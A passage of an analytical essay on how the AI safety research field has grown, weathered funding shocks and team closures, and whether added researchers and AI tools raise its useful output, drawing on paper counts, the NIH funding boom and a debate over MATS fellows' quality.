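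Data on individual grantees could separate the effect of the fund's collapse from that of ChatGPT's release. The fund had paid some AI grants in full before it collapsed and defaulted on others. ChatGPT could have influenced both groups, but only one lost its money. If the unpaid grantees were much less likely to be working in AI safety two years later, the grants had affected the field's size. If both groups stayed at the same rate, people were finding other support or working without it. The fund published many of its grants, so this comparison is possible, but nobody seems to have made it. The sample would be small, at 76 grants, and the fund may have paid its most urgent cases first.

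### Teams and institutes that closed

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, said its staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

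Three research groups in the 2025 staff count also closed or ended their technical work in 2024. They included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Owen Cotton-Barratt had worked on returns to research, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had studied the theory of safe AI since the early 2000s.

| What ended | People affected | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
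| FHI, April 2024 | 10 | Other institutes and new projects; its founder, Nick Bostrom, started a small research nonprofit |
| MIRI's theoretical research, 2024 | 10 | Some continued independently; MIRI itself turned to advocacy and policy |
| New York University's Alignment Research Group, 2024 | 5 | Its head, Samuel Bowman, moved to Anthropic |
| Superalignment, May 2024 | About 14 departures from OpenAI's wider safety staff | Leike and several colleagues joined Anthropic; Sutskever founded a company |
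| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, February 2026 | Six or seven | Other teams at OpenAI; its leader became "chief futurist" |

The four losses of 2024 affected about 39 people, or 6% of the technical staff in the 2025 count. By the time of that count, technical organisations founded in 2024 had 83 staff. Most of the 39 probably stayed in the field, which would make the net loss even smaller.

An event study of the paper counts couldn't detect a loss of this size. OpenAI researchers appear on about 3% of the safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences. Without those papers, the 2025 total would have been about 3% lower, in a year when Silva's count rose by 121%.

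Most of these closures also had causes other than a withdrawal of outside money. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining contracts. MIRI gave up most of its technical research because its leaders no longer believed it could succeed in time. In both cases a host or a board made the decision, and donors might have kept giving.

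The closures are better evidence about how easily researchers can move. Leike announced his new job at Anthropic less than two weeks after he resigned from OpenAI. He could move that quickly because another well-funded company wanted his skills, so the quick recovery was partly a product of outside demand. Several employers cutting their safety teams at once would have been a much harder test.

Some people did leave. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at the Future Fund until it collapsed and then joined Superalignment. OpenAI dismissed him a month before the team ended, and he started an investment firm. Headcounts would not show this because they don't track people from one employer to the next.

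The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is the hardest case to count as a loss of research. OpenAI set up the team in September 2024 mainly to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. The closure could matter as a sign of the company's priorities, but it removed few if any researchers and is too recent for its effects to appear in the conference record.

### Governments change direction

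Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute dropped "Safety" from its name that June. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, treats both changes as part of a wider political turn. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability law, Congress considered blocking most state AI laws, and a G7 statement on AI that summer didn't contain the word "safety".

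This was a large shock if political interest was driving the field, but governments seem to have withdrawn only small amounts of money. Kraus allows that the British change could be mostly a rebranding, and the institute has grown since. In 2023 the institute promised to study bias and misinformation, but it later said that it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Under Silva's definitions, bias belongs to ethics, so dropping it would not change the narrow count of safety research. Moving the same staff to other risks could raise that count.

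The American centre gets $10 million a year, and Coefficient Giving's planned increase for 2026 is about 65 times as large. Even if the government had closed the centre, donors could have replaced its budget.

Kraus's account also makes the shock hard to date. The change of American administration was one cause, but France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models by late 2023, a year before the election, to protect its own AI companies. Researchers and funders who followed these debates could have seen the retreat coming.

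Safety's share of Silva's papers rose from 4.0% in 2024 to 6.4% in 2025, but most of the 2025 papers came too early to show whether the field still needs government support. Among the large conferences of 2025, only NeurIPS and EMNLP, which supplied 35% of the papers, had deadlines clearly after the British change. None had a deadline after the American change in June.

The 2026 conferences are a better test, because submissions closed in September 2025 for ICLR and January 2026 for ICML. Safety's share of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences was about 4% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. At ICLR and ICML in 2026, it was 8.3%. Whether that is a slowdown depends on how much growth was expected. If the share had grown by the same percentage as in the previous year, it would have reached about 9%, or roughly 100 more papers than the actual number. If it had gained the same number of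 percentage points, it would have reached a little over 8%, in line with the actual figure. Three yearly figures are too few to choose between these baselines, and NeurIPS could still change the 2026 figure.

Other outside drivers were growing throughout. *Brainrot* reports that generative AI grew from about 15% of papers at leading conferences in 2022 to about 50% in 2025, while safety, broadly defined, grew from 9% to 12%. AI companies and philanthropists were also spending more. The governments' retreat removed one fairly weak source of demand while stronger ones expanded.

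### When the money really stopped

The funding shock in American biomedical research was much more clear-cut. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that funds most academic medical research in the country, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion, or about 15% growth a year. Over the next four years the budget rose by only about 7% in total, while research costs rose roughly twice as fast, so the agency's buying power shrank.

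This growth came from a decision by Congress, not from within the field. One agency controlled most of the money, and no other funder was big enough to make up the difference. If a field built by outside demand shrinks as soon as that demand levels off, biomedical research should have shrunk after 2003.

Biomedical research kept growing for years after its funding boom ended in 2003, as measured by grant applications. The NIH received about 24,000 applications for research project grants in 1998, about 35,000 in 2003 and more than 45,000 in 2006. Applications rose by about 8% a year during the boom and about 9% a year in the three years after it. Someone who ran an event study on applications alone would conclude that the end of the boom had no effect and that biomedical research was feeding its own growth.

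The success rate fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. Multiplying it by the number of applications gives roughly 10,500 new awards in 2003 and 9,000 in 2006, a fall of about 14%. Applications rose partly because universities had built laboratories during the boom and hired scientists who would need grants to keep their jobs. Students and postdoctoral researchers who had started in the good years were also finishing their training and applying for the first time, and people whose applications failed revised them and applied again.

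Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen (2009) examined this episode in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, written when politicians were proposing a similar increase for other sciences. They argued that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown had caused serious adjustment problems, especially for younger researchers, and that science budgets should grow more smoothly. An established scientist who loses one grant may have another, but someone seeking a first grant has no other grant to rely on and may leave research.

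The boom produced some internal feedback, since the larger field trained more scientists who then wanted to stay in it, but it couldn't produce the money to employ them. Similarly, in AI safety, trainees and mentors can multiply the number of applicants, but most nonprofit jobs still depend on a few donors.

Application numbers and paper counts would be poor early warnings of a funding slump in AI safety, because researchers would keep publishing work from grants already paid and people already in training would keep applying for jobs. The share of good applicants who find a post, and the number of recent trainees still in the field two or three years later, should fall sooner. Fellowship acceptance rates alone would be hard to interpret. At MATS they fell while the field's funding was rising, because more people applied for a limited number of places.

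The NIH case is also a closer parallel to a cut by Coefficient Giving than the FTX collapse is. When FTX failed, a larger donor could support many of its grantees. Coefficient gives nearly seven times as much as the next largest donor. If it stopped or sharply reduced its grants, AI companies and governments might hire some of the researchers, but no other philanthropist gives enough to take over its grants.

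## Does each added researcher achieve more?

AI safety research could keep growing, and even survive the loss of its largest donor, while its thousandth researcher added less than its hundredth did, so neither growth nor survival would show that the field has increasing returns.

Even rising output per researcher doesn't quite show that each added researcher is achieving more. Suppose the first 100 researchers in a field produce 100 useful results, the next 100 add 400, and the 100 after that add 300. The average rises from 1 result per researcher to 2.5 and then to about 2.7, but the third group added less than the second, so returns had already begun to fall. On an S-curve, the average keeps rising for a while after the steepest stretch.

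### What one would measure

The obvious measure is useful results per FTE. A result might count as useful if another team builds on it or a company changes how it trains or tests its models because of it. Judges would have to assess a sample of each year's research after a delay, because the value of a 2025 result may not be clear until 2028.

Another measure is how long a newcomer takes to produce a first useful result. If a larger field has better software, courses and supervision, this time should shrink as the field grows. Training programmes know when their fellows started and could record when each produces a first result, but none seems to have published such figures.

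Donors would care most about the cost per result, which can rise even if each researcher achieves as much as before, because pay differs so much between employers. Transformer reports that the average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, so the same experiment can cost several times more depending on who runs it. Coefficient Giving plans to commit nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and the cost per useful result will rise unless that money eventually produces nearly three times as many.

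### Papers per researcher

Papers per full-time-equivalent researcher is the only ratio that existing data allow, and the result is implausible. Silva counted about 63 safety papers a year in 2021 and 2022, and 1,282 in 2025. McAleese estimated about 300 technical staff for 2022 and 604 for 2025. That is 0.2 papers per researcher in 2022 and 2.1 in 2025, a tenfold rise in three years.

People outside the staff count wrote most of the papers, so this ratio divides the output of one group by the size of another. If half the 2022 papers and a sixth of the 2025 papers were linked to a tracked organisation, linked papers per FTE would still have more than tripled, from about 0.10 to 0.35. But many linked papers have university co-authors, whose time isn't in the staff count either.

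Organisations may also have changed where they publish. The AI professor David Krueger wrote in 2023 that one reason safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine-learning conferences was that they didn't know how to write the papers. An organisation that has since learned how would look far more productive even if its research hadn't changed.

### Better tools for everyone

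AI tools can raise output per person in a field of any size. The best-known estimate comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*. They trained a detector to recognise abstracts written with a language model's help, and dated each researcher's adoption to the first abstract it flagged. After adoption, researchers' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on a biology preprint server and 60% on a social science one, compared with similar researchers who hadn't adopted the tools.

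Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption produces a rise even when the tools do nothing. Imagine a researcher whose average output never changes, and a detector that flags papers at random with probability p. The month before the first flag contains no flagged paper, by definition, and a month is more likely to contain none if the researcher posted few papers in it. The comparison therefore starts from an unusually quiet month. If papers arrive at random, expected output in that month is (1 − p) times the normal level, so the return to normal looks like growth of

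1/(1 − p) − 1

At p = 0.147, this is a false gain of about 17%.

Renault and his co-authors also repeated the analysis on real arXiv data, replacing the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find". The apparent gain was as large as with the detector. The journal *PNAS* has since published the critique, according to RITM, Renault's research centre.

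The original team accepts that the distortion is real but argues that it is too small to explain their finding. In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), they flagged papers at random at the detector's rate, 0.147 at their looser threshold, and found that the detector still gave a larger gain than random flagging. They also identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared those adopters' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, which excluded the quiet month. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on the detector's strictness, but this comparison had no control group. Adding a deliberately cautious one reduced the gain to about 7%. The same tests on data from before ChatGPT found no gain.

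A gain of 7% to 25% is much too small to explain a threefold rise in linked papers per FTE. However, the study left out the core AI subjects, where most safety research belongs, and its data end in June 2024, before companies released models that can carry out long research tasks. The study also doesn't claim that the tools caused the gain, because people who adopt new tools early may differ from those who don't.

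More papers may not mean more useful results, either. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without a language model, but less likely if they were written with one. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that scientists who use AI produce more and get more attention, but that their research as a whole covers less ground and prompts less follow-up. If that holds in AI safety, output per person could rise while each additional paper adds less.

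The newest AI tools may be weakening the link between output and headcount. Contaldi found that single-author papers rose by 70% within a year in mathematics and in condensed matter physics. In quantitative biology they rose by 44% even though total output fell. Some of these authors may have used an AI agent where they would once have needed a colleague. But about two-thirds of the extra mathematics papers came from growth in the number of authors, so higher output per author can't be the main explanation. In October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, citing thin and machine-written papers. The AI categories haven't surged so far, but if they do, the limit will make later preprint counts hard to compare with earlier ones.

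### Separating tools from returns

Economists often describe output with a formula that could separate the two effects:

useful results = A × N^β

N is the number of researchers, and A stands for tools and anything else that raises everyone's output. Returns increase if β is above 1 and diminish if it is below 1. If a field doubles in size while its useful results quadruple, whether returns are increasing or diminishing depends on how much of the rise came from A.

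| Gain from tools | Gain left for the doubling in size | β | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 1.32 | Increasing |
| 2 times | 2 times | 1 | Constant |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 0.68 | Diminishing |

An analyst could estimate the gain from tools by studying a field that uses the same tools but hasn't grown. The field would need to do similar work, because tools help some kinds of research more than others. Contaldi compared theoretical and experimental particle physics, which share conferences and funders. Growth in theory papers rose from 4% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%. AI safety includes both theory and experiments, but its experiments mostly run on computers, where an AI agent can do much of the work. Research on the reliability of ordinary AI systems might be a good match, although it has probably lost researchers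 to safety.

### Are the recruits getting better or worse?

If newcomers are weaker than the people who joined before them, each added researcher could achieve less even as tools improve. Ryan Kidd and Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, argued about the quality of newcomers to MATS in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd said the bar for entry had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka replied that the median fellow had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts, and that he had thought MATS accepted this in order to run larger ones. He said that by the end of a programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

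Kidd answered that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a programming test, had consistently risen, though he gave no figures. He rejects the claim about half the fellows. But he would bet that the average fellow now spends far more time on experiments than on reading about AI strategy, compared with three years earlier, and he considers this good. Habryka accepts that newer fellows may be better machine-learning researchers. Much of the dispute is therefore about what a safety researcher needs to know, which higher programming scores can't settle.

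Habryka also doubts Kidd's reading of the other two measures. He suspects ratings rose because MATS added mentors who mainly want machine-learning skill. Placements could rise for a similar reason, since the companies hiring machine-learning researchers have the most money. He asked for ratings broken down by mentor. That would be an improvement, because one person rating fellows in 2023 and again in 2025 is more likely to apply the same standard than two different people.

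Kidd concedes that the fraction of strong "connectors", MATS's term for people who link theory to new lines of experiment, seems to have fallen, though their number has generally grown with the programme. If, for example, these valuable researchers made up 20% of the 60 fellows in 2023 and 15% of the 98 in 2025, their number would have risen from 12 to about 15, so 38 extra places would have produced only about three more. The programme would then be doing more good in total, but with diminishing returns for this type of researcher. This doesn't undermine Kidd's argument for growth, because he expects a larger field to achieve more even if the average researcher is weaker.

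Neither side can use MATS's falling acceptance rate as proof, because the rate doesn't depend on how many applicants are strong. Suppose 100 people, 30 of them strong, apply for 33 places. A perfect selection process would fill 91% of the places with strong applicants. If 2,300 people then apply for 98 places, the acceptance rate falls from 33% to 4.3%. Strong applicants could fill at most 61% of those places if there were 60 of them, but could fill every place if there were 300.

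Habryka goes further and argues that one would expect the rate to fall if selection were getting harder. As a programme becomes more prestigious, more applicants learn what its selectors reward and present themselves accordingly. Kidd, who had quoted the rates, agreed that they weren't counter-evidence by themselves. He said he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards.

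A measure that Kidd and Habryka both accept would have to cover what fellows did after their fellowships. Each could name some judges, who would assess a random sample of work from every cohort two years after that cohort finished, without knowing which cohort produced it. Hiding the cohort would be difficult, since a paper about a 2025 model can't come from the 2022 cohort. The judges would also need to agree beforehand on whether a well-run experiment on an unimportant question counts as useful. Habryka has offered something similar, a bet on how a group of new organisations that Kidd admires will have turned out in five years, with a small panel of trusted outsiders to decide.

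Habryka claims that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about as aligned as Anthropic's models, and concludes that the large safety teams at AI companies have made little difference. He offers no measurements. Even if he is right about the models, the gap could be small because companies copy one another's published methods and safety research has spread widely, not because the research failed. Kidd says that Anthropic's safety work has some value and would like to see more people working on safety at both companies.

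### Beginners in a boom

A boom also brings in people who are new to the subject, and their early work may be a poor guide to what they will achieve later. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured, across millions of papers and patents, how far researchers moved from their previous subjects. The further they moved, the less impact their new work had. This penalty has grown over the past five decades, and it also applied to scientists who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic.

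The pandemic is a useful comparison because it was an outside shock that quickly pulled researchers into a new subject. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* warns that many of them may have lacked the right background and that such hurried research may be unreliable. AI safety has had more time, and many of its newcomers come from closely related work. Someone who switches from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots can reuse most of what they know, but a lawyer who takes up AI policy after 15 years in another area has more to learn.

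A fast-growing field has many inexperienced newcomers, so it looks less productive than it will be once they have experience. A drop in average quality during a boom might therefore be temporary rather than a sign of diminishing returns. Comparing researchers at the same career stage would help distinguish the two. If researchers who entered in 2024 produce better third papers than those who entered in 2020 did, newcomers are probably achieving more, whatever their first papers were like. The comparison would still have to account for better tools and for people who leave, since those who stay long enough to write a third paper are likely to be the better researchers.

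Citations can't simply replace the judges in such a comparison. A growing field produces more papers that can cite earlier work, so a paper tends to collect more citations than one of the same quality would in a small field. Comparing each paper with others from the same year would remove that advantage, but it would also hide any improvement in the field as a whole.

### What the added papers are about

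Returns also depend on which problems newcomers choose. Silva found only 28 papers on scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk, although these topics are central to the case the field makes to the public. This fits the complaint by one of Kidd's critics that newcomers drift towards easier problems. If the complaint is right, one more researcher on red-teaming, which has 422 papers, may add little, while one more on control, which has two, might add a lot. A single figure for the field's returns would average over these cases.

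The way these papers test their claims makes their usefulness harder to judge. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, 1.1% study people and 0.8% draw on deployed systems. A method that scores well on a benchmark may not make a deployed model safer, and very few of these papers have evidence that could show whether it does.

The figure of 28 is probably too low, because Silva gives each paper one main topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception could count as interpretability. The count of the three main machine-learning conferences puts 101 of its 2,328 safety papers (4.3%) under the same four headings, which is about three times Silva's share but still small.

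Many researchers on these topics would reply that they publish in places Silva leaves out. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very slow for research on the latest models. Others post on arXiv or LessWrong instead, and some who expect human-level AI within a few years don't want to spend time writing papers at all.

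The reply makes Silva's share of 1.3% unreliable as a measure of effort. Adding about 210 outside papers and reports on these four topics would raise their share to 10%, if nothing else were added. That many could easily exist after six years. But researchers on other safety topics also publish outside conferences, and including their work would lower the share. Finding the actual share would require sorting preprints, forum posts and company reports by the same rules.

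Work outside conferences also gets less independent checking, so it is harder to tell how much of it is useful. Transformer describes a paper arguing that research on scheming risks repeating the mistakes of studies that claimed to have taught apes language. According to the paper, a small, overlapping group writes most of the scheming papers and already expects such behaviour, which makes over-interpretation more likely. The paper calls for stronger evidence without dismissing the risk.

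Interpretability, the largest topic in Silva's data with 761 papers, offers more direct evidence that growth can waste effort. Some researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the step-by-step computations inside a model, ignore the academic literature and rediscover existing methods, which adds papers without adding knowledge. Around the end of 2025, Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work in this area. That decision may reflect the company's own priorities, but it suggests that at least one well-funded team thought its researchers could achieve more on something else.
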